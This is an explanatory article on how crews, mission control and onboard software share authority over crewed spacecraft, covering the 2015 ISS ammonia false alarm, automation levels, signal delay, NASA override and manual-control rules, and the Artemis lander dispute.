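# How AI Systems and People Share Control of Crewed Spacecraft

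## Who controls a crewed spacecraft

A crewed spacecraft carries people into space and keeps them alive there. The crew, mission control and onboard software share control of it. The crew operate its hatches, switches and displays. Mission control, a team on Earth, monitors the spacecraft and sends it commands by radio. Onboard software operates the equipment from moment to moment. Some of these programs follow rules that people wrote, while others learned their behaviour from data.

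Engineers disagree about how the three should divide the work. It helps here to distinguish authority from responsibility. Authority is the right to decide or act without anyone else's approval, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. A program may have the authority to close a valve, but a person is responsible if the valve should have stayed open.

Most of the knowledge used to run the International Space Station, which has had people aboard since 2000, is on the ground. The station sends all its sensor data to Earth, where nearly all the analysis happens (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018, *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*). Each console in mission control covers one subsystem, such as power or cooling, and a flight director leads the team. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts,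 in 22 specialities, with a combined 660 years or so of console experience. The controllers can command much of the station remotely, and they talk the crew through procedures step by step.

The crew have far more direct contact with the station than the controllers do. They can smell a leak, take an air sample, put on a mask or pull a hatch shut. But they have far less data about the machinery. When NASA wanted astronauts to manage a water analyser by themselves, it had to give them schematics and data displays that crews do not normally have, according to Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

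The software monitors the sensors continuously and can switch off a fan or a pump immediately, but only under conditions that its designers foresaw. Dempsey (2018) writes in *The International Space Station* that, for most systems, a newly certified controller's job after a failure is to verify that the software has already reconfigured the system and then call an expert.

### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

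The station uses water to collect heat inside the modules and ammonia to carry it to radiators outside. The heat passes from the water to the ammonia in heat exchangers, where the two liquids flow past each other without mixing. Ammonia is toxic, and its loop runs at about ten times the pressure of the water loop. A crack in an exchanger would therefore push ammonia into the water and from there into the cabin.

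Early on 14 January 2015, the level in the accumulator of one of the water loops rose by 15 percent to 55 percent, and the loop pressure rose by about 5 kilopascals (Harding, 2015, *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*). The accumulator is a small tank that takes up changes in volume. The readings matched the pattern of an ammonia leak, so the software sounded the toxic-atmosphere alarm, turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The three astronauts on the American side put on masks, joined three cosmonauts in the Russian segment, which has no ammonia, and closed the hatch behind them.

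Controllers now had to work out whether the leak was real, with less data than before. Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards had failed their self-test in a multiplexer-demultiplexer, a computer that relays data and commands, and controllers lost the reading of the accumulator level. Other signs of a leak were missing, so they briefly called off the evacuation. Then the cabin pressure began to rise, and they ordered the evacuation again. *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (CBS News, 2015) quotes the station's programme manager as saying that day, "It looked like a no-kidding pressure increase."

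The rise was real and looked like proof of danger, but ammonia had not caused it. Harding attributes it to the emergency response: the still air, the equipment controllers had powered down, and perhaps the breathing masks. One air monitor could have shown whether ammonia was present without anyone opening the hatch, but it was unplugged in the Japanese module, where nobody could now reach it.

Hours of analysis followed. Controllers restarted the water loop, then switched the suspect data unit off and on again, and the accumulator reading returned to normal. The crew went back in wearing masks at 2:06 p.m. Houston time and found no ammonia, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). That report gives the time of the alarm as 3:58 a.m., about ten hours before the crew's return. Dempsey gives an earlier time for the alarm, 2:49 a.m., but says the crew returned after nine hours.

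No one made an obvious mistake. The software applied its rule correctly to a false reading, and the crew were right to flee. Only ground controllers had enough separate measurements to notice that they were inconsistent. Even they found this hard, because engineers had more or less ruled out both a real leak and the data fault that set off the alarm. Dempsey writes that the team had believed the data fault was "not even credible", and a NASA risk model put the chance of a leak from a frozen heat exchanger at about 1 in 1.4 million.

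Vera lists what flight controllers consider in such cases: how long they have, what the next worst outcome would be, whether a common cause explains several symptoms, and whether other cues confirm the alarm. In January 2015, no other cues confirmed the alarm, and a single failing unit could explain both the bad reading and the dead cards. A written procedure would have been little help with that kind of inference, because response procedures are, in Vera's phrase, "one failure deep".

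### Time to effect, fault protection and safing

Most arguments about authority depend on how long the controllers have to act. Engineers call this time to effect, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. Badger and colleagues use a similar measure, time to criticality, which starts at the first sign of trouble. When a fault stays hidden for a while, time to criticality is the shorter of the two and the only one anyone can use.

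When time to effect is short, designers rely on fault protection, software that detects a fault, isolates the faulty part and restores the function. Engineers also call this fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). It is part of fault management, which also includes prevention and diagnosis and which NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* treats as part of systems engineering. To certify a space system as fit to carry people, a process called human rating, NASA requires that the system be able to isolate and recover from known faults that would be catastrophic. NASA acknowledges in its guidance that no design will catch every such fault in time.

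Safing is an automatic move to a safe state after a fault. It may not restore any lost function, and it can shut down a useful one. In 2015, for example, the International Space Station's software stopped the ventilation to slow the spread of a gas. The station also has automatic responses to fire, rapid loss of pressure and a toxic atmosphere. *International Space Station Automated Safing Responses to Hazardous Atmosphere* (2004) describes these as aids to the crew's own response.

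Modelling suggests that the automatic response to an ammonia leak on the International Space Station helps the crew but still depends on them to close a hatch within minutes. *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*, by Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues, simulated a ruptured heat exchanger with the 2012 automatic response, which stopped the airflow between modules but left a cabin fan running in the module next to the Russian segment. If the hatch stayed open, ammonia in the passage to the Russian segment reached 10,000 parts per million within 15 minutes of entering the cabin. A level of 300 is immediately dangerous to life. If the crew closed the hatch after five minutes, the passage peaked at about 300, and after two hours of mixing the level in the Russian segment was down to about 14.

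### Levels and stages of automation

"Automatic" covers a good deal of ground, and the usual way to divide it up comes from undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels between full human control and full computer control. In the form that later writers usually give, they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
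2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it.
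10. It decides and acts without any reference to the human.

A single number cannot describe a system in which software does one part of a job and people do another. The station's response to the ammonia reading was at level 7, because the fans stopped and the alarm sounded without anyone's approval. But people closed the hatch, judged the evidence and decided when to go back, so level 7 would be an odd description of the station as a whole that day.

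*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the 2015 incident, information gathering was almost wholly automatic. Software made the first analysis, which was wrong, and controllers made the second largely by their own reasoning. The decision to stop the fans was programmed into the software, and the decision to shelter came from a drill the crew had memorised. Such agreed responses resemble flight rules, which are decisions a team makes before a mission about what to do in foreseen situations. People on the ground made a new decision to reopen the hatch. In the action stage, the software operated the vents, the crew operated the hatch, and controllers reset the data unit by radio.

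The split is useful because the stages fail differently. An automatic action saves time when the analysis behind it is sound, but when the analysis is false, it wastes a day's work, or does worse damage if nobody can undo it. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a controller might spend the first minutes of a failure checking what the software has just done.

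### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" is confusing here because NASA documents use it for two separate abilities. A spacecraft can have either one without the other. Machine autonomy is the ability of software to choose and carry out actions without a human command. Independence from Earth is the ability of the crew and spacecraft together to operate without mission control.

Frank describes two trials on the station that show the difference between machine autonomy and independence from Earth. In one, astronauts took over managing the water analyser from ground teams on 22 occasions in seven months, while software tracked the data, detected faults and suggested plans. That was a step towards independence from Earth with rather little machine autonomy. The other trial concerned a rack of experiment equipment. One human action started a script that issued 59 commands and monitored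 236 items of data, in effect doing part of three flight controllers' jobs. In the first run, a person on the ground started the script, so there was considerable machine autonomy but no independence from Earth.

When a spacecraft is empty, more autonomy means more power for the software. Frank also reports a ground test in which software ran a simulated habitat with no crew, planning its power use and responding to any of 159 faults. But on a crewed spacecraft, "more autonomy" may mean more power for either the crew or the software, and those can be opposite proposals.

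### What the signal delay leaves time for

Independence from Earth matters because radio takes time. Call the signal delay, the one-way travel time of a message, *d*. News of a fault needs *d* to reach Earth, controllers need some working time *w*, and their command needs *d* again to come back. Help from the ground arrives in time only if

2*d* + *w* < *T*,

where *T* is the time to effect. At Mars the delay can reach 22 minutes, the figure that Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, use. Even if controllers knew the answer at once, so that *w* were zero, it would arrive 44 minutes after the question.

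Some faults, however, cause harm within seconds. If a lander is 500 metres above Mars and falling at 50 metres per second when its braking engine stops, it will hit the ground in about eight seconds, ignoring drag from the thin air. Controllers on Earth would learn of the failure more than 21 minutes after the crash.

For a hole 1.27 millimetres wide, Duchesne and colleagues calculated that ammonia would enter the cabin 10.75 minutes after the heat exchanger failed. The crew would then have about 15 minutes to recognise the leak, retreat and seal themselves off. That gives them just under 26 minutes from the failure, and advice from Earth would arrive 18 minutes too late.

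Slow faults give the ground more time to respond. According to Harding, ammonia from a small enough leak might take up to a day to reach a measurable level in the cabin air. Subtracting 44 minutes from a full day still leaves the ground more than 23 hours, enough time for a group of specialists to debate the problem.

Near the Moon, the one-way delay is little over a second. Frank describes simulations that used delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for lunar missions, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. At 1.2 seconds, a question and its answer take 2.4 seconds, which is negligible in the ammonia leak but 30% of an eight-second emergency. The 300-second delay represents Mars when it is closer than its farthest distance from Earth. Even then, the round trip takes ten minutes, so controllers would have only 45 seconds to think if they wanted to act before ammonia reached the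 cabin.

Communication delay also slows diagnosis, even when nobody is in immediate danger. Diagnosing the January 2015 problem took at least nine hours, with the crew and the ground in constant contact. If each question and answer took 44 minutes, they could complete only twelve exchanges in nine hours.

Control is therefore fairly easy to assign for the fastest and slowest problems. Software handles faults that kill in seconds, wherever the spacecraft is, and Earth can handle problems that develop over days, even when the spacecraft is at Mars. Vera proposes that the ground should manage everything that is not urgent on Mars missions. Most of the dispute is about problems that develop over minutes, when a crew has time to act but may not have time to understand what is wrong.

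### The software of late 2026 and the five positions

Most of the software that controls crewed spacecraft in late 2026 is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules and can trace its behaviour back to them. Some of what NASA calls artificial intelligence is conventional too. The experiment rack, for example, ran on a script written in something close to plain English. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, have a much smaller role. Language models on board serve as AI assistants, which inform or advise the crew but cannot themselves change the state of the spacecraft. Lopez-Francos and colleagues apply the same limit in a ground prototype that replays the 2015 ammonia alarm as if it had happened on a voyage to Mars.

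Five groups disagree about several matters, including whether that line is in the right place. The first group thinks the crew must be able to override the software, meaning stop or replace what it is doing, and NASA's human-rating rules protect that power. The second would let the software fly because they consider people too slow and too variable for the most important moments. The third would leave decisions to mission control, which has data and specialists that no small crew can match. Supporters of adjustable autonomy, a design in which the software's share of the work can change during operation, want authority to shift with the time available, the signal delay and the state of the crew. The fifth group would allow AI in the cabin only as an adviser that cannot act on the spacecraft.

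## The case for letting the crew override the software

The oldest of the five positions is that the crew should have final authority over the software. Its supporters accept that software will do most of the flying, but they want the crew to be able to stop it or take over, because the crew may notice something the programmers never considered and because the crew will die if the software is badly wrong.

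American astronauts argued for crew control from the start. The test pilots NASA chose in 1959 for Project Mercury, its first crewed programme, wanted as much control of the spacecraft as was feasible, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions. They asked why NASA would send a pilot who did not operate the spacecraft. Most engineers in the Space Task Group, the NASA team that ran Mercury, had worked with piloted aircraft for years and agreed with them. An early plan for training Mercury's flight controllers also put the astronaut above mission control. Controllers were to send commands only through him or with his agreement, unless he had passed out, according to *Management Learns Its Limits*, a chapter of NASA's Mercury history.

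Throughout 1959, the Army rocket engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, who supplied Mercury's first boosters, thought of the astronaut as a passenger.

### Test pilots and systems engineers

David Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, the main history of this dispute, follows test pilots and astronauts who did not want to be "spam in a can". In an earlier chapter for NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Mindell traces the two sides to different industries. The pilots came from flight testing, where they flew new aircraft to collect data and judge how well each one suited its pilot. Many of the engineers came from missile programmes such as Atlas and Polaris, where they had learned to design a vehicle, its computers and its ground equipment as a single system without a pilot. One writer for the Society of Experimental Test Pilots complained of a great effort "to design man out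 of the cockpit".

Pilots held up the X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s, as their main example of the value of human control. Researchers used it partly to study the human role in reentry, which they had expected to be too difficult without a human at the controls. A 1969 press release about the programme praised the human pilot's undiminished capability for "coping with the unexpected", which is the central argument for an override. The flights gave that argument weaker support. According to Mindell, pilots mastered reentry easily with the help of redundant automatic systems, and their main job became monitoring and managing those systems.

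Neil Armstrong, then an X-15 pilot, wanted to go further and fly the Saturn rocket by hand from the launch pad. He and his colleagues ran simulations of a multistage rocket that was inherently unstable, to a degree that varied with the remaining fuel. Pilots could keep it steady even under high acceleration if their displays were good enough. In a 1960 paper, they wrote that a pilot who merely rode along was "very expensive cargo", but that one inside the control loop might make the launch more reliable and flexible.

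Armstrong lost that argument, and on Apollo computers flew the launch, the journey to the Moon, the entry into lunar orbit, the return and the reentry. The astronauts flew only the docking and the lunar landing, both with a computer's help, and they spent at least as much time managing the computer as flying. Even the landing was less manual than it looked, because the commander's stick sent signals to a program that controlled the vehicle.

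Still, on all six landings the commander took over from the automatic system. Supporters of crew control cite this fact most readily, but a successful landing by hand does not show that the computer would have crashed. Mindell also points out that manual landings let NASA and the public see the flights as a human achievement, which gave everyone a reason to prefer manual control. The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system too, but its pilots landed it by hand every time. They left most of the reentry to the computers, and only Joe Engle, another former X-15 pilot, flew the Shuttle manually all the way down from 25 times the speed of sound.

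In the Soviet Union, engineers had more influence than cosmonauts over how spacecraft were controlled. Designers often saw the person on board as a "weak link" in the control system, according to the introduction to the book's section on *Human and Robotic Exploration*. Gerovitch writes in the same volume that many cosmonauts called the result "the domination of automata".

### What the crew must be able to control

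NASA later wrote much of the pilots' case into its human-rating rules. It issued the current general set in December 2023 as a standard, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), carrying the rules over unchanged from an earlier document. Four clauses cover the crew's control of the spacecraft. They do not distinguish between software that follows written rules and learned systems, so both would have to comply.

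Under clause 4.4.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or that could do so through the unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft. An abort is a forced early return to Earth.

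This does not mean the crew must have a switch for everything. NASA gives the example of the valves that meter propellant to an engine. A person probably could not work them one by one, but could use a throttle that moves many of them at once. Designers also have to consider whether a person could react quickly enough for the control to be useful. NASA justifies giving the crew such controls by saying that "in many scenarios" the crew improves the system's performance. It gives no figures for this in the standard, so the claim needs support from flights and experiments.

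Clause 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to override "higher level" software, by which NASA means the programs that start an abort, reconfigure the spacecraft or change its mode of operation. The requirement applies only if switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. For example, a lander balancing on its engine may need a steering correction several times a second. If the software stopped steering and the pilot took two seconds to take over, the lander could tip over. NASA does not require an override in such a case, even if the software is performing badly. Long before any emergency, each programme works out which cases are exempt, together with NASA's technical authorities, the specialists who oversee safety independently of the programme's managers.

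The rules for launch combine automatic action with human override. When the spacecraft detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically, software must start the abort by itself, because there is too little time to wait for a person. The crew and controllers on the ground must also be able to start an abort, since NASA expects both to have more data than the automatic system. Under clause 4.4.2, the crew can also block an abort that the software is about to start. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a human vetoes it, except that the crew is not guaranteed enough time to veto.

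### Flying by hand

Clause 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). NASA calls control of the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival".

How much protection an override gives depends on which part of the software the pilot can bypass. A spacecraft's flight software usually does three jobs. Navigation estimates where the spacecraft is and how it is moving, guidance works out a path to the target, and flight control fires the engines and thrusters to follow that path.

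The design NASA considers most robust gives the pilot an independent flight control system. Commands from the hand controller reach the thrusters without passing through the ordinary software, so the pilot can still steer after a failure in navigation, guidance or flight control. NASA's minimum requirement is much weaker. It lets the pilot bypass only guidance and send commands to the same flight control system that the software uses. This is enough if guidance produces a bad path, but if the flight control program freezes, the pilot can't steer. Apollo's landing controls were closer to this minimum than to an independent system, because the pilot's commands passed through a program before reaching the engine.

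NASA explicitly rejects a third design, in which the guidance software offers the crew a list of options and they choose one. For example, a lander's guidance program might propose three landing sites but contain a mistake that makes it start braking too late. The crew could choose any of the three sites, but the lander would still brake too late. NASA defines manual control of the flight path as the ability to fly any path that the flight control system can fly, and a list of three options doesn't give the crew that ability.

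The rules generally favour the pilots, but they make exceptions. Nobody can steer a capsule that is hanging under passive parachutes, or change the orbit of a station that has no working engine. The most important exception, which follows the rocket engineers' view, covers the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet, or 30 kilometres. A small departure from the planned path during this climb can overload or overheat the rocket, and the crew usually have no source for the safe limits except the guidance software. NASA reasons that if the crew can only follow the software's instructions, they gain nothing by following them by hand. Armstrong's simulations had shown that a pilot could keep a rocket stable, but not that a pilot would do it better than the software.

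NASA adds that manual control is unsafe unless the crew can see what the spacecraft is doing. They need some combination of displays, instruments, video and windows, and engineers must verify in a cockpit that these are adequate.

### The Cooper-Harper rating

A spacecraft can carry out every command and still be very hard to fly, so Clause 4.5.2 sets a standard for handling qualities. It uses a scale that George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. The scale came from test piloting and expresses a pilot's opinion of an aircraft as a number. Mindell describes how test pilots' opinions formed part of the research data.

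Engineers set two performance targets for a specified task, one desired and a looser one that is adequate. The pilot flies the task, then considers up to three questions in order: whether the craft is controllable, whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the craft is satisfactory without improvement. The first "no" sets the range of the rating, and the pilot picks a number within it based on how much effort the task took.

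| Rating | The pilot's judgement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory without improvement | 1 |
| 4–6 | Adequate performance is possible, but the craft's faults warrant improvement | 2 |
| 7–9 | Controllable, but adequate performance takes more than a tolerable workload | 3 |
| 10 | The pilot will lose control at some point in the task | – |

Suppose a pilot must keep a capsule pointed at a docking port, where the desired limit on error is half a degree and the adequate limit is two degrees. A pilot who stays within half a degree with little effort would rate the capsule 3 or better. One who works hard and stays only within two degrees would rate it about 5, and one who can barely keep it from tumbling would rate it 9.

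NASA requires Level 1 only when no failure has degraded the flight control. After such a failure, or when the task is inherently difficult, Level 2 may be acceptable. Engineers can hardly promise that a damaged spacecraft will fly well, but a crew is most likely to need manual control after something has failed. The pilot who takes over may then find the craft harder to fly than it was in normal practice.

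### The deep-space rules

NASA has a separate set of rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), also known as HEOMD-003, is in Revision B, which took effect on 21 May 2024 and still appears to be current in late 2026. It applies to other vehicles that crews will need, such as landers and habitats, but not to the Orion capsule or the Space Launch System rocket, which stay under NASA's older procedure. NASA has several rulebooks because it certifies a spacecraft for particular missions. A NASA spokesman told Spaceflight Now in 2010 that people might otherwise assume a craft rated for low Earth orbit was safe to fly to the Moon or Mars.

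The two sets have almost the same wording on override, manual control and handling qualities. The exception for the climb through Earth's atmosphere has moved from the manual-control rule to a note below it, so the rule itself has no exceptions. This changes little in practice, because a lunar lander never carries its crew up through Earth's atmosphere. Bayt also ties monitoring more closely to override, saying that the crew need the information to decide whether the system is performing adequately or whether they should intervene.

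Other differences exist because the crew are far from help. The spacecraft must alert the crew to a serious fault wherever they are on board, and quickly enough given how soon the fault will take effect. It must also be able to keep the crew alive without contact with Earth, although Bayt allows an exception for slow hazards when the crew can go home in another vehicle.

NASA can waive any of these rules. The head of exploration systems has to endorse any waiver of the deep-space rules. NASA's chiefs of safety, engineering and medicine and the director of the Johnson Space Center, or their delegates, also have to agree.

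### When an override helps

The best reason to let the crew override the software is that NASA itself has doubts about it. Its engineers test critical programs heavily, but they concede in the standard that for complex software "it is very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". They therefore require a way to limit the damage when a program goes wrong. A backup computer may not provide this, since identical copies of a program can fail together. A person does not share the program's errors and may recognise a situation that its designers left out.

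But a person needs time. If the crew take *n* seconds to notice the fault, *u* seconds to understand it and *a* seconds to act, the override can work only if

*n* + *u* + *a* < *T*,

where *T* is again the time to effect. Take the lander that loses its braking engine eight seconds above Mars. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice, three to understand and one to act, the lander has two seconds left in which to respond, which is probably too few.

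Understanding a problem can take far longer than noticing it or acting on it. In the ammonia alarm of January 2015, the crew noticed the problem at once, and restarting the fans would have taken moments. Finding out that the alarm was false took at least nine hours and a large team of specialists. An astronaut who had overridden the software in the first minute would have been right that there was no leak, but only by luck. If the leak had been real, the fans would have spread ammonia through the station.

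Designers can shorten the first two terms. NASA's human-rating requirements include that automated systems show the crew their status and that the crew be able to override them or shut them down. Showing status helps less when the software has bad data. If it relies on a broken sensor, it will display that sensor's reading, and the crew will need an independent source, such as a second instrument or a window, to discover the error.

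An override also gives the crew a way to cause an accident. On Apollo 8, the first flight to the Moon, Jim Lovell pressed the wrong button and erased the computer's memory. According to Mindell, NASA had sworn that no astronaut would make that error.

To protect against such slips, NASA requires in clause 4.3.3 that the system tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including a controller on the ground, without a catastrophic event. Engineers must check this with a formal analysis of human error. Clause 4.3.4 extends the protection to times when another part of the system has already failed, which is when a hurried crew is most likely to press the wrong thing. The usual protections, such as a guard over a switch or a request to confirm a command, catch slips but also add to *a*, the time the crew need to act when they are right.

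A rough calculation shows what the argument turns on. Let *f* be the chance that the software fails dangerously on a flight, and *s* the chance that the crew then save the spacecraft by overriding it. Let *w* be the chance that they wrongly override healthy software, and *k* the chance that this mistake destroys the spacecraft. For small *f*, the override saves more flights than it loses if

*f* × *s* > *w* × *k*.

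As an illustration, if the software fails on one flight in 1,000 and the crew rescue half of those, the override saves one flight in 2,000. If crews also intervene wrongly on one flight in 100, and one in 100 of those mistakes is fatal, the override loses one flight in 10,000 and is well worth having. If one in ten of the mistakes is fatal, it loses one flight in 1,000, twice as many as it saves. Because the software works on most flights, even rare crew mistakes on those flights can outweigh the rescues.

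Most of the clauses can be read as attempts to improve one of these numbers. Good displays and handling qualities raise *s*, and tolerance of inadvertent action lowers *k*. These measures help less when a crew misreads the situation and deliberately overrides software that is working correctly. That action is mistaken but not inadvertent, so a spacecraft could pass the test in clause 4.3.3 and still be vulnerable to it. Bayt addresses this problem more directly with a requirement that the 2023 standard lacks. Designers of deep-space systems must first try to prevent human error, then make it less likely and help people detect and correct it, and finally limit its effects. For a deliberate override, that means giving the crew a chance to discover that the software was right and a way to return control to it before the mistake becomes fatal.

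## The case for letting the software fly

Supporters of automatic flight want software to fly the spacecraft from launch to landing while the crew monitors it and makes less urgent decisions, such as whether to dock now or wait a day. They doubt that crews save more spacecraft than they endanger. Some would keep manual control for emergencies, while others would leave it out wherever it adds more risk than it removes.

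The simplest argument for letting the software fly is speed. A flight program can read its sensors and correct the engines dozens of times a second. A pilot expecting a signal needs a few tenths of a second to respond, and a surprised pilot may need several seconds. A lander falling at 50 metres per second loses 50 metres of height for every second the pilot takes to respond.

Software also flies the same way every time, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a person. They run a landing program through thousands of simulated landings, each with slightly different engine thrust, fuel load and sensor errors. If the true chance of a crash is *p*, the chance of *n* landings without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 landings without a crash, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the program crashes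 less than about once in 1,000 landings. If an astronaut makes 100 practice landings without a crash, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the astronaut's crash rate is below about 3 in 100.

But simulated landings test the program only against problems that engineers thought to include, and any error in their model of the engine or the ground is repeated in all 3,000 runs. Adding more runs doesn't answer the pilots' argument about coping with the unexpected.

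Automatic flight also lets people who are not pilots travel to space. Blue Origin's New Shepard, a rocket that makes short flights to the edge of space, began carrying people in July 2021 with no pilot on board and about two days of training for its passengers. That September, a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule spent three days in orbit carrying four people who had never been to space before. Even professional astronauts may be in poor condition to fly a landing. Months of weightlessness disturb the sense of balance, and a crew arriving at Mars would have to land just as gravity returned.

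### From Vostok to Crew Dragon

The Soviet engineers who regarded the cosmonaut as a weak link designed Vostok, the first crewed spacecraft, to fly without his help. It carried Yuri Gagarin once around the Earth on 12 April 1961. Vostok had no digital computer. Timers, sensors and radio commands from the ground turned the craft and fired its braking engine.

Nobody knew how a person would behave in weightlessness, so the designers locked the manual controls behind a three-digit code and put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. They reasoned that a man who could open the envelope, read the code and enter it was fit to fly. Several colleagues told Gagarin the code before launch, and he never needed it. The lock was an early protection against mistaken overrides, though it would also have delayed a justified one. Four years later, on Voskhod 2, the automatic system failed to point the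 craft for its return, and the crew had to aim it and fire the engine by hand.

Docking came next. On 30 October 1967 two uncrewed Soviet craft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, made the first automatic docking in orbit with a radio system that later Soyuz craft used in improved forms. Antennas on the two craft lock on to each other and measure their distance apart, closing speed and relative direction. The approaching craft fires its thrusters to cancel any sideways drift, slows as it gets closer, flies around until it faces the docking port and then moves in at well under a metre per second. On crewed flights, the crew watch the approach and can take over.

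Taking over from the automatic system did not always help. In October 1968 the system brought Soyuz 3 to within about 200 metres of an uncrewed Soyuz, and Georgy Beregovoi then steered by hand. He did not realise that his craft was upside down relative to the target, and he used up his docking propellant without making contact. The automatic equipment could also fail. In 1974 it malfunctioned as Soyuz 15 approached the Salyut 3 station, and the crew went home without docking. In 1997 a cosmonaut was steering a Progress cargo ship by remote control when it hit the Mir station.

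Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts since May 2020, relies on its software much more. Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety on SpaceX, Blue Origin's moon landers* that it has made all its dockings with the International Space Station autonomously. On the first crewed flight, Doug Hurley steered the capsule briefly as a test and then let the software dock it. The docking software is conventional, and the station is a cooperative target because it holds steady, carries reflectors for Dragon's sensors and stays in a well-known orbit. Dragon's record is therefore strong evidence for automatic docking but weaker evidence for automatic landing on rough ground.

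### Automatic launch abort

During launch even NASA wants the software to act first, with the crew and ground controllers able to start an abort as well.

An automatic abort system uses sensors to track conditions such as engine pressure, the rocket's rate of turn and the electrical connections between stages. A program, or a set of relays on older rockets, compares the readings with limits engineers chose before the flight. Usually more than one sensor must show a problem, so that a single broken instrument cannot end a good launch. When the readings pass a limit, the system normally shuts down the rocket's engines to keep it from following the capsule, then releases the capsule and fires the escape motors. Once these burn out, the capsule drops the parts it no longer needs, turns to the right attitude for descent and opens its parachutes.

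A short delay greatly reduces how far a capsule gets from the rocket, because the distance grows with the square of the time spent accelerating. A capsule that accelerates away at 40 metres per second squared is 180 metres from the rocket after three seconds. If the crew spend the first two of those seconds deciding, it is only 20 metres away.

Soyuz MS-10 lifted off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan on 11 October 2018 with Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague on board. About two minutes later, the rocket's four side boosters were due to fall away. A pin that workers had bent during assembly prevented a valve on one booster from opening, so no gas came out to push the booster's nose outwards. The booster swung into the core of the rocket and broke open a fuel tank, and the rocket lost control of its attitude.

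The abort system detected this and triggered the escape. The rocket had dropped its escape tower a few seconds earlier, as planned, so smaller motors on the casing around the spacecraft pulled the crew away at a height of about 50 kilometres. Their capsule coasted up to about 93 kilometres and fell back steeply, subjecting the two men to nearly seven times normal gravity. It landed by parachute about 400 kilometres from the launch pad, 20 minutes after liftoff, and both men were in good health.

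Neither Hague nor his crewmate had started the abort. The casing still covered their windows, and Hague later described being shaken from side to side and then seeing a warning light for a failed booster. A pilot with an abort handle might have reacted in time, but he would have reacted later than the machine and to the same signal.

Ground controllers have had to step in when the automatic system failed. On 26 September 1983, a fire at the base of a Soyuz rocket burned through the cables that should have triggered the escape system. Two controllers in separate places had to press their buttons within seconds of each other to send the command by radio. The escape tower pulled the two cosmonauts away just before the rocket exploded.

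An abort is violent, so a false one is also dangerous. In December 1965 the engines under Gemini 6 shut down just after ignition, while a clock in the cabin wrongly indicated that the rocket had left the pad. The flight rules called for Wally Schirra to eject himself and Tom Stafford. Schirra had felt no movement, so he waited, and the two men launched in the same spacecraft three days later. A program that followed the written rule would have ejected them. Designers of automatic aborts would reply that the program could also check a motion sensor, which would have prevented the ejection.

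### Crew Dragon's waiver

NASA has already let SpaceX depart from its manual-control rule once. SpaceX originally wanted Crew Dragon to have only touchscreens, with few flight commands for the astronauts, while NASA wanted something close to a joystick. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let astronauts fly the capsule by hand through the touchscreens, according to reporting quoted in The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026).

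NASA also gave Crew Dragon a waiver of the rule. Presumably the touchscreen controls did not meet all of the rule's requirements, since it applies to every phase of flight. Before it carried anyone, SpaceX had years of experience with automatic flight to support its case. Its cargo capsule had been in service since 2012, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The early cargo capsules, however, flew themselves only to within about ten metres of the station, where an astronaut caught them with a robotic arm. Those flights tested automatic approach and reentry but not automatic docking, which SpaceX first tried on an uncrewed test flight in 2019.

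### The dispute over the lunar lander

The disagreement has returned with the spacecraft meant to land astronauts on the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme. SpaceX won a contract for a lunar version of its Starship in 2021, and Blue Origin won one for its Blue Moon lander in 2023. NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, examined both contracts in *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004, 10 March 2026).

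The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the intent of the manual-control rule, and that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". They were most concerned about the critical design review, when the design is supposed to be settled. Without a solution by then, the review might "lock in automation as the only available landing method", or SpaceX might have to make large changes late, according to passages quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew Safety* (2026). The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to protect its schedule. At the time of the audit, the review was due in August 2026, according to New Space Economy.

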